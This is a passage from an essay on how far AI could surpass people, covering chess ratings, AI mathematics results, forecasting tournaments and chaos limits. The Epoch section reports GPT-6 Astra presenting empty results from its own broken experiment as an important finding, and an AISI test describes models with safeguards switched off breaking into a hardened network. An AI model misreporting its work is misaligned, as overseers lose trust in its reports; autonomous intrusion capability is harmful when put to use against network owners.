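Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, so *t* is seven. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22 per cent. The chance that it ends within ten years is 59 per cent, so the law doesn't justify certainty that progress will continue for decades. The result also depends heavily on the starting date. Counting from 1956, when AI research got its name, gives only a 3 per cent chance of an end within two years. And the law predicts only how long a trend will last, not how far above people machines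 will be when it ends, or whether it will end by slowing down or by speeding up.

One reason AI might stop near human level is that language models learn mostly from what people have written and from people's ratings of their answers. A machine that only imitated people might end up about as good as the people it imitated. AlphaZero avoided this by playing against itself, which worked because the rules of chess determine who wins. A plateau near human level is therefore more plausible in work where a person's opinion is the only available test of quality.

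Experienced forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. Williams recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025. One miss doesn't discredit their other forecasts, but 2.3 per cent was a very confident estimate for a process that nobody understood well.

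### Three possible ceilings

When nobody knows the limits, it is sensible to assign some probability to each of several possibilities. Robbins has Pinker dismiss Alexander's odds of catastrophe as "moods with decimal points". Such numbers aren't measurements, but even invented odds can show which beliefs are consistent with each other and which matter most.

Suppose there are three possible ceilings on how well any system could do one kind of work, such as designing drugs. If the ceiling is near human level, the best possible system would be only slightly better than the best people. If it is well above that level, a system could have a large lead, and if it is far above, an enormous one. A fairly sceptical person might give these possibilities odds of 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

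Those odds cover only the limit on performance. This person also has to estimate the chance that people can build a machine with a large lead within, say, 20 years. It is zero if the ceiling is near human. They put it at 20 per cent if the ceiling is well above us and 30 per cent if it is far above us, because under a higher ceiling a design can fall a long way short of the best and still beat us easily. The overall chance of a large lead in drug design is

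0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.12, or 12 per cent.

Now suppose that a machine beats everyone at chess by a wide margin. This rules out a near-human ceiling for chess, and the chances of the other two possibilities rise to 60 and 40 per cent. The effect on drug design depends on how closely its ceiling is related to the ceiling for chess. If the two are unrelated, the odds for drug design don't change. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the ceilings are the same, and otherwise they are unrelated, the chance of a near-human ceiling for drug design falls from 50 per cent to 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent.

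| Ceiling | Odds at the start | Chess, after the result | Drug design, after the result | Chance of building a machine with a large lead in drug design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near human | 50% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Well above | 30% | 60% | 42% | 20% |
| Far above | 20% | 40% | 28% | 30% |

The chance of a large lead in drug design rises from 12 per cent to about 17 per cent. So a machine's victory shows that a large lead is possible in the task it won, but only makes one more likely in related tasks. A hundred more victories at board games would add very little, because they would all be evidence about much the same kind of work.

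A bounded-domain superintelligence needs a large lead in most kinds of work at once. If the chance of such a lead were 17 per cent in each of ten unrelated kinds of work, the chance of a lead in all ten would be about one in 50 million. But if a single advance would deliver all ten, the chance would still be 17 per cent. The odds therefore depend heavily on whether machines' skills keep improving together, which Alexander and Pinker were arguing about.

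The example also shows how much someone has to know to be confident. To bring the original 12 per cent below 1 per cent by changing only the odds on the ceilings, a sceptic would have to be about 96 per cent sure that the ceiling is near human. It is hard to see what could justify that confidence without a theory of intelligence. The sceptic would do better to keep the original odds on the ceilings and cut the chance of construction to 2 per cent, which also gives an overall figure of 1 per cent, since most things that physics allows don't get built in any given 20 years. Anyone who puts the overall chance at 90 per cent has to be at least 90 per cent sure that the ceiling is high, and at least as sure that people will find a way to build the machine if it is. Ignorance makes both extremes hard to defend, and most of the remaining disagreement is about construction.

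### Who has to prove what?

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks this much uncertainty should make us less worried. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he recommends "radical agnosticism". Nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to, and he says nobody can foresee the results of AI either, so every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely. He adds that destruction is much easier to describe than a complicated future that avoids it, so people who argue about the outcome for long enough talk themselves into pessimism.

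Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that "we have no idea what will happen" doesn't imply "it will be fine". Suppose astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long heading for Earth. Killing everyone might be only one of a hundred things the aliens could want, but that wouldn't make its probability 1 per cent, because the hundred needn't be equally likely. Precedents don't help much either, because the answer depends on which ones we count. Of perhaps a hundred major inventions since farming began, none has killed everyone, but Alexander says that each time a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one, the earlier one died out.

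He is less convincing when he says that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50 per cent. By that rule, each of the three ceilings would get 50 per cent, which adds up to 150 per cent. Cowen is inconsistent too, because he predicts that the good effects of AI will considerably outweigh the bad, which a radical agnostic couldn't know.

In Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), Cowen complained that Alexander had misrepresented him and left out his main point, that AI is coming anyway. He had already considered the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replied that we can't stay on the ground, because the long period without radical technological change is ending whatever we do. He also argued that if the United States held back, China might take the lead, and we would lose immense benefits, including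 help against other threats to humanity. This argument is better than the one from agnosticism because it doesn't depend on how likely any particular disaster is. But even if AI is coming, people can influence how fast it comes and how carefully companies test it.

In 1945, the physicists who built the atomic bomb worried that the explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk by a sceptic, explains that they could calculate a satisfactory margin of safety because they understood the laws governing nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody can do such a calculation for superintelligence, so its builders cannot prove that it is safe and its critics cannot prove that it is dangerous. The outcome therefore depends largely on which side has to prove its case.

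Scientists usually place the burden of proof on whoever makes the surprising claim. Williams agrees that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and he remains sceptical that superintelligence is imminent. But he finds no conclusive argument against it, and concludes that the possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. These positions are compatible, because it can be reasonable to prepare for something you don't expect, as people do when they insure their houses against fire.

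The computer scientist Michael Littman has objected that safety work can come too early, comparing it to engineering airbags "before we've thought of the idea of cars". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who quote him, answer that AI is already in use, and that waiting for the danger to appear is like buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning. Littman's comparison was more persuasive when he made it in 2015 than it is now. He still has a point, because measures designed for machines that nobody can yet describe may turn out to be useless.

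Precaution also has downsides. Pinker accepts that AI is dangerous but thinks "doomerism" may be counterproductive. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes a passage from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that we should focus on looking after ourselves and those we love. This suggests that frightening people may be a poor way to get them to cooperate. It doesn't show that the warnings made anyone selfish, because people who already felt that way may have been readier to believe them.

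More generally, if the imagined harm is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability can seem to justify any sacrifice. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people equals eight expected deaths, and anyone can invent a scenario that likely. Precaution needs some reason to think the probability isn't tiny, and the reason must be stronger the more the precaution would sacrifice. Testing new models and funding safety research sacrifice little compared with the possible harm, so they are justified as long as nobody can rule the danger out. A worldwide ban could delay cures for diseases that kill millions of people, so its supporters need evidence that such a machine is within reach and that its lead would be dangerous. Cowen makes much the same distinction in practice. He has funded research on making AI do what people want, but he dismissed the 2023 call for a six-month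 pause.

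## How far above people do machines get in work that can be checked?

Games are the easiest place to measure how far machines can surpass people, because the rules determine who wins and a new game can start immediately. Chess also has a rating scale used for both humans and machines.

### Ratings, draws and solved games

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that the International Chess Federation adopted in 1970. Players gain points when they score better than their ratings predict and lose points when they score worse. A win counts as one and a draw as a half. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

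*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

| Rating lead | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

Magnus Carlsen's chess rating reached 2,882 in 2014, the highest any person has had. The engine Stockfish is rated above 3,600 on the lists that testers compile from games between engines. If Stockfish leads by 700 points, the Elo formula predicts that Carlsen would score fewer than two points in 100 games, for example from three draws and 97 losses. This estimate is rough because the best engines now play almost entirely against each other, and the human and engine rating scales may no longer match.

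Engines may have little room left to improve, at least against strong opponents. If perfect play leads to a draw, even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who makes no losing mistakes. An engine that drew 98 of 100 games against a perfect player and lost the other two would score 49 per cent, which the formula converts into a gap of only seven points. Organisers of engine tournaments already start many games from lopsided openings, because the top engines draw nearly every game that starts from a balanced one.

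In other games, the best human players may be closer to perfect play or further from it. The checkers champion Marion Tinsley lost fewer than ten serious games in more than forty years. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so Tinsley was already close to perfect play and no machine could have beaten him often. In chess, computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer. In one of these positions a player can force checkmate, but it takes 549 moves, far more than any grandmaster could work out.

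A large lead can also hide serious weaknesses. In 2023 an amateur Go player, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a program that was much stronger than any professional in ordinary play. He used a trick that researchers had found by training a second program to look for the first one's mistakes. The Go program wasn't efficient in Yudkowsky's sense, because people could find better moves than it did.

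Chess and Go programs can do only one thing, and general-purpose models are still weaker than people at some games. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, tested general-purpose models on that card game and its sequel, which involve both luck and skill. The models won more than 90 per cent of games at the easiest setting but at most 20 per cent at the hardest, where the best human players of the original game win most of the time. A few months earlier, the models could barely win at all.

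General models did better at TIS-100, a puzzle game about writing programs for a tiny imaginary computer. Players have spent a decade making their solutions faster and shorter. In Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026), 16 language models got the manual and between 10 and 45 minutes for each of 55 puzzles, without seeing the players' leaderboard. On 18 of the puzzles, they found trade-offs between speed and size that no player had recorded. Within days, players had improved most of the models' programs. Evidently, neither the players nor the models had found the best possible solutions.

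### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, we can measure machines against problems that people have tried and failed to solve. In June 2026, the best model answered only six or seven of ten research-level questions correctly, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). By December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) described the leading systems as superhuman at solving open problems.

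Damon Binder (djbinder), who researches AI risk, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, which makes it harder to pick only those that suit AI, and counted how many had been solved. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The most solved in any single year before that was four. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes his tally for the top 300, in which AI systems or people working with them resolved 88 problems in 2026 and people working without AI resolved seven. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November with the help of internal Claude models.

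Techno | Phil | oSoph equates the progress of those six months to about 25 years of earlier research, a fiftyfold speed-up. This doesn't mean the models are fifty times better than a mathematician, because problems had accumulated for decades and a new method can quickly solve all those within its reach. The pace should then slow unless the method keeps improving. The count also combines results from AI working alone with results from people using AI, so it mostly compares mathematicians who have these systems with mathematicians who didn't.

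The cost of a solution gives a better sense of how far ahead machines are. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the results OpenAI released on 6 October, which covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its model. OpenAI counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. It has since withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. A typical result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, OpenAI paid between about $1,700 and $17,000 for each full solution. A mathematician could easily spend years on one of these problems without solving it.

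Counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by searching through enough cases, appear to be a minority of the machines' results. In Binder's top 300, they made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share in OpenAI's release, 78 out of 372.

The originality of the proofs is harder to judge. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer calls OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems "deeply creative". Both used a trick from his own work, replacing one kind of geometric object with another. He repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing. A model that has read the whole literature can try everyone's tricks on every problem, which would give it a large lead over any single mathematician even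 if it never invented a trick of its own.

The search for unusual elliptic curves shows what such a lead may lack. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and number theorists look for its solutions in whole numbers or fractions. One solution is *x* = 3, *y* = 5. A standard rule for combining solutions turns it into another, *x* = 129/100, *y* = −383/1000, and then into infinitely many more. This curve has rank 1 because a single starting solution generates all the others. Curves of higher rank need more independent starting solutions, and nobody knows whether there is a limit to how high the rank can be.

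People took 18 years to raise the record rank of an elliptic curve from 28 to 29, according to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*. Claude then found curves of rank at least 30 and 31. It beat the human record in days, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. The record is now at least 32. *Rank ≥ 32* (2026), a page in the mathematician Andrej Dujella's online tables, credits it to Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li and lists 32 starting solutions, which anyone with a computer can check.

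Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, published in November 2026, treats the same searches as a sign of what AI can't yet do. AI made a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006 much more productive but didn't replace it, and the searches left open the deeper question of whether ranks have an upper limit. That is a real limit on AI, but the evidence comes from one problem, and people haven't found a replacement for the technique either.

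A lead in pure mathematics also brings little immediate power. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for the October results, although he has no doubt that some would follow once people understood the ideas.

### A hardened computer network

Hacking is closer to the abilities that would matter in a catastrophe. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks, and the latest, Zero Energy, is the hardest so far. Its designers followed good security practice and did not plant a way in for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

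The journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and the older GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The test network had taken five months to design, build and secure. The models ran existing tools, but they also formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools.

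The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended. Nobody was defending the network either, whereas a security team that noticed the intrusion could have cut it off. The result shows that a model can reliably break into a well-built network that nobody is watching. This is a big change from April, when a model first got through AISI's small, weakly defended network.

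The test doesn't show how far the models are above people, because we would also need to know how often skilled human attackers succeed on the same network and how long they take. Once a model passes every time, the test also can't show how much harder a network it could handle. The models have reached the top of this test, but much better performance on the task may be possible.

The evidence from real software is less dramatic. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from August, found that people were reporting software flaws faster, but that reports of the more severe categories had sped up less. Databases of flaws that attackers had exploited were growing much more slowly than databases of known flaws. A count of discoveries, like a count of solved problems, can therefore exaggerate the practical effect. The note predates the Astra results, so the gap may have narrowed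 since.

### An ordinary job

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested the leading models on work its employees do, such as graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. Its staff marked the output against the standards they apply to a human colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best two models met 65 per cent of the criteria on average, whereas Epoch would hand over a task only at 100 per cent.

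A model can score 65 per cent and still fully complete very few tasks. If a piece of work had to meet ten criteria, and a model met each one 65 per cent of the time independently of the others, only about one piece in 75 would meet all ten. Failures probably cluster in the harder parts of a task, so this calculation overstates the problem. But Hong and colleagues say that every task would have needed revision or rejection if a person had handed it in.

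Some of the mistakes were basic. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little room to write their answers, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty results as an important finding about what the models could do. Claude Fable 5.1 was asked for a chart in Epoch's usual style and given many examples, but it included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

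Better models arrived within weeks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two in its title, which were then at the top of Epoch's index of general capability. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened network 12 times out of 12, but neither it nor the other five models met one small organisation's standard for an employee doing office work.

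Even a model that met Epoch's standard would fall well short of a bounded-domain superintelligence. But a model can go quite suddenly from failing a task to taking it over. Epoch removed one simple charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and it now partly automates that step.

### Why checking matters so much

A Go player finds out who won within hours, a proof checker accepts or rejects each proof, and a hacker can tell whether they got in. Developers can use such results to train a model by rewarding whatever succeeds, and users can let the model try again until something works.

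The same model can give very different results depending on how well its answers are checked. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in 60 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent, but someone has to recognise the correct answer. A user who can't tell good answers from bad ones and picks one of the 60 at random is still right only 5 per cent of the time. If a reviewer accepts every correct answer and one in ten of the wrong ones, the reviewer will accept on average three correct answers and nearly six wrong ones from the 60 attempts.

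Checking in mathematics has recently become almost perfect. In a formal proof, every step is so small that a computer can verify it. Until this year, writing one was slow and required an expert. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on AI and mathematics, describes how a swarm of Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into this form in 11 days in September. By November, the same job took 30 hours. A company called Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 small errors in 47 published papers. Models that can write formal proofs can check their own work without a human referee for each attempt.

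Even here, someone has to write down precisely what counts as a solution. Left to Solve, a website where anyone can set an AI agent to work on an open problem and a proof checker checks the result, lists 57,410 problems, but only 1,939 already have a statement in Lean, the language its checker uses. Most other work has no equivalent. An employer can't write down in advance everything that makes a chart clear or a research plan worth following.

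### Does open-ended work really lag behind?

These results fit Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's claim of a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. The claim rests partly on their own experiment, in which AI agents wrote research papers without a fixed target. In their words, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a November test with 25 machine-learning research challenges. Five models were given 12 hours and powerful chips, and had to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five fell short of the target. Epoch's models also did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement.

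These studies use different tasks and different judges, so their agreement is some evidence of a gap between models and people. They are less informative about its size. Missing a target shows that models are behind people only if people can reach it in the same 12 hours, and journals reject most human papers too. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Someone who tested models on research mathematics in June would have found them useful but unreliable, and that finding would have been badly out of date by October.

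Some people already report good open-ended work from AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, had Fable 5.2 produce original academic research that he found interesting and useful. Mollick calls the model "jagged AGI" because it is so much better at some things than at others. One professor's judgment is weaker evidence than that of a panel of reviewers who don't know what to expect, but his example shows that AI can succeed at such work.

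"Open-ended" can also mean either that nobody knows beforehand what the product will look like or that the product is hard to check, and work can have one property without the other. Nobody knows in advance what the proof of a famous conjecture will look like, yet a computer can check it. Designing a chart is much more routine, but only a person can say whether the chart is clear. The models did far better at the conjectures, so the quality of checking seems to matter more than whether the product is known in advance. If so, performance will improve fastest in work where developers find cheap and reliable ways to judge the results. This may include much of engineering, where simulations and tests can help judge the results. Improvement will take longer where it takes years to tell whether a result is good, as with a business strategy or a new field of research.

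### How close are present systems?

Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes a forecast that AI will very shortly be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". The forecast has largely come true for proving statements that someone has already written down. But professional mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, invent the concepts needed to ask them, and teach other people to understand the answers. Nobody has a count of those achievements like Binder's count of solved problems, and the story of the elliptic curves suggests that AI's lead in this work is smaller, if it exists at all.

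Outside mathematics, present models look more like the "savant" in the diagram of twenty spokes than like a bounded-domain superintelligence, though they have many more long spokes than a pocket calculator. They are far better than people at finding proofs, and probably at breaking into unmonitored networks, but worse than a competent employee at planning an experiment and noticing that it has gone wrong. This unevenness also complicates Alexander's argument that skills improve together. All these skills have improved from one generation of models to the next, but they started at very different levels, so a common cause can raise every skill without bringing them all above the best people at the same time.

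## How far above people can prediction and persuasion go?

Gaining power requires anticipating events and getting other people to cooperate, so it depends more on prediction and persuasion than on most other skills. Critics of superintelligence often think people are already near the limit of what is possible in both. Greater intelligence helps a mathematician prove more theorems, but it may not help much in predicting who will win an election if the result depends on things nobody can know.

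### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Physics sets some limits on prediction. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that even a machine with unlimited computing power and memory, if it had to obey the laws of physics, would face a low ceiling when predicting chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. A bounded-domain superintelligence would be less capable than that machine, so it could not get past the ceiling either.

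*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates how fast uncertainty grows on a simplified pinball table. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, and the player tries to keep it there as long as possible. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gap *L* between disks is at least 5 centimetres. If the ball's path is off by a small distance *d*, the curve of the disk puts the angle of impact off by at least *d*/*R*, and the ball leaves in a direction that is off by twice as much. By the time it crosses the gap, its path is off by at least 2*Ld*/*R*, which is at least 5*d*.

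The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If the player could place the ball to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the error after 12 bounces would be at least 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player couldn't tell whether the ball would hit the next one. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

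The same reasoning gives a prediction horizon for any chaotic system. If an error starts at δ₀ and grows at a rate λ, it reaches δ₀e^(λ*t*) after a time *t*. A forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest one we can tolerate, Δ, which happens at about

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

The prediction horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so even enormous improvements in measurement extend it only a little. If the error grew tenfold per bounce, measuring a million times more precisely would add six bounces, since a million is 10⁶. On Heninger's table, where the error grows fivefold, the same improvement adds eight or nine. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and a machine with atomic precision can predict about twelve. A machine that thought a million times faster than the player but measured the ball no more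 precisely would gain almost nothing, because the geometry is easy and the prediction is limited by uncertainty about where the ball started.

Weather is the best-known chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson note that after about ten days, detailed forecasts become worse than quoting the historical averages for that place. In 2019 the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that cutting the errors in today's starting measurements tenfold would extend forecasts by up to five days. Further improvements would add less, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster than errors in large weather systems. The team estimated that day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes can ultimately be predicted no more than about two weeks ahead.

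Chaotic systems are still predictable in some ways. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next June, but we can be confident that June will be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might be better than us at finding such statistical patterns, although in some systems the patterns change unpredictably.

### Room for improvement in hurricane forecasts

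Even where a ceiling exists, people may not have reached it. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, described in *Nature* in August 2026, forecasts three days ahead about as accurately, on average, as earlier models did two days ahead, according to AFP. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model's forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30 per cent better at five days, but its forecasts of their strength were only about as good as the center's.

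AI weather models start from much the same measurements as the older models, but they learn how storms develop from decades of past weather instead of solving equations for the motion of the air. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from using the measurements better, in ways that generations of meteorologists had not. An extra day of warning is very valuable to a city that may have to evacuate. But it extends the forecast only modestly, and no successor to this model will be able to predict on which day next year a hurricane will reach Miami.

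### Steering needs less foresight

Several readers of Heninger and Johnson's post replied that intelligence is mostly for influencing events, which takes less foresight than predicting them. We don't know the weather on a given day next winter, but we build houses that will withstand it. Heninger similarly observes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps where its motion is predictable, so they rarely need to know what it will do among the disks.

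Feedback makes an even bigger difference. Suppose a player could measure the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre after every bounce and nudge it back on course. The error would grow to about half a millimetre before each correction reduced it to a tenth again. The player could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely by looking only one bounce ahead, even though nobody could predict its path for 13 bounces. The effects of small pushes also grow as fast as small errors, so someone who understands a chaotic system well can move it a long way with little effort. In the 1980s, NASA engineers used small course changes to send an old spacecraft repeatedly past the Moon, whose gravity provided most of the force needed to redirect it to a comet.

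A controller, however, needs continuing access and has to act before the errors grow too large. Commenters pointed out that opponents can counteract an intervention by reacting faster, and can make themselves harder to predict by basing some decisions on chance. One suggested that if a machine had to keep adjusting what it told someone to influence them, a nature retreat might be enough to end that influence. Chaos would therefore hinder a machine that had to plan everything in advance much more than one that could observe and respond.

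### Two predictions from 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor think similar limits apply to human affairs. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", caused by randomness in the events themselves, and that people are already close to the best possible performance at them. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

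Scott Alexander quotes both predictions in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026). He generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but says he has never found a decisive refutation of this one argument. He proposes forecasting as a test. If AI levels off once it matches the best human forecasters, there may be something special about the human level, and other skills may level off there too. If it keeps improving, we should expect it to pass the human level in other skills as well. He thinks the answer will be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

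We can separate the two sources of error with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a probability *q* and someone forecasts *p*, their expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term is the irreducible error. For an event with a 30 per cent chance, even a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21. Someone who says 40 per cent expects 0.22, of which only 0.01 is avoidable. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the best human forecasters' error is mostly irreducible.

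But *q* depends on what the forecaster knows. An outsider may be very unsure whether two companies will merge next month, while their directors are almost certain. A machine that finds more of the relevant information than a person does therefore has a lower irreducible error. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) describes how a system from Preseen, an AI forecasting company he works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travels. He says a language model can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take him a week.

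### Forecasting tournaments

Early claims that AI had matched superforecasters relied mostly on questions whose answers were already known. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), for example, reports results statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters on the ForecastBench benchmark. In such tests, a search engine may reveal the answer by showing the system an article written after the event. The forecasting site Metaculus, in its review *AI Forecasting in 2026*, considers this the most careful of the early claims but still prefers tests on events that haven't happened yet. Another early study, Lu's *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), tested models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that the best seemed to beat the site's crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts.

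Metaculus runs a regular contest between its professional forecasters and AI bots on questions about the following months. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the early 2026 contest, in which ten professionals had three days to answer each of 99 questions and could discuss them and see one another's forecasts. The bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see what the professionals had said. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on 198 other questions, then combined each team's answers. On a question that resolves "yes", the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the professionals', so zero means a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better.

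| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 is like giving a 49 per cent chance to something that happened when the professionals gave it 60 per cent. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a summer score so close to zero that the two teams were practically level. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot individually, compared with nine in the spring.

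The spring result's 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which was narrow enough to rule out a large lead for either side. At the upper end, the bots would give about 61 per cent to outcomes that the professionals gave 60. The result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about trained people in teams. The professionals may also have had more than simple tools, since top forecasters now use AI for research.

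But the result doesn't show that the bots have reached a ceiling. Any system that improves steadily from below human level to above it will match people at some point, and the bots made up nearly all of a large deficit in about a year. Their further gain between spring and summer was too small to distinguish from luck. If the professionals typically gave 70 per cent to whatever happened, a forecaster with perfect foresight would beat them by 36 points. Nobody knows how many of those points a better forecaster could gain, and two close seasons aren't enough to find out.

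### Superforecasters and market prices

ForecastBench takes half its questions from databases and half from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Earlier in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would match superforecasters in November. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions.

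Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the result, but its main criticism is fair. The human scores come from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute itself warned that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

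Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters see the market's price before they answer, so they can do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. Only the superforecasters and Cassi's system seemed to beat it when tested individually. On a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 50, ForecastBench's standard models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

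These results are some evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A market price combines the knowledge of many people, and improving on it is hard for both people and machines. But the price isn't an upper limit on accuracy, since the superforecasters seem to have beaten it slightly. We also can't infer much from market prices about questions that no market covers.

Machines can also gain a lot by being faster and cheaper, even if they are no more accurate. Alexander asked one AI forecasting service whether the number of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, charged $8 and gave an estimate of 7 per cent, within a human superforecaster's range of 5 to 10 per cent. Hiring a team of superforecasters could take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. He also reports that Preseen's founder said his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi,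 a prediction market. The system could search hundreds of markets a week for mistakes that a skilled person would need hours to find. A second gain of the same proportion would have brought him more than $100 billion, but the founder said he couldn't do it again because his system had already taken most of the easy money.

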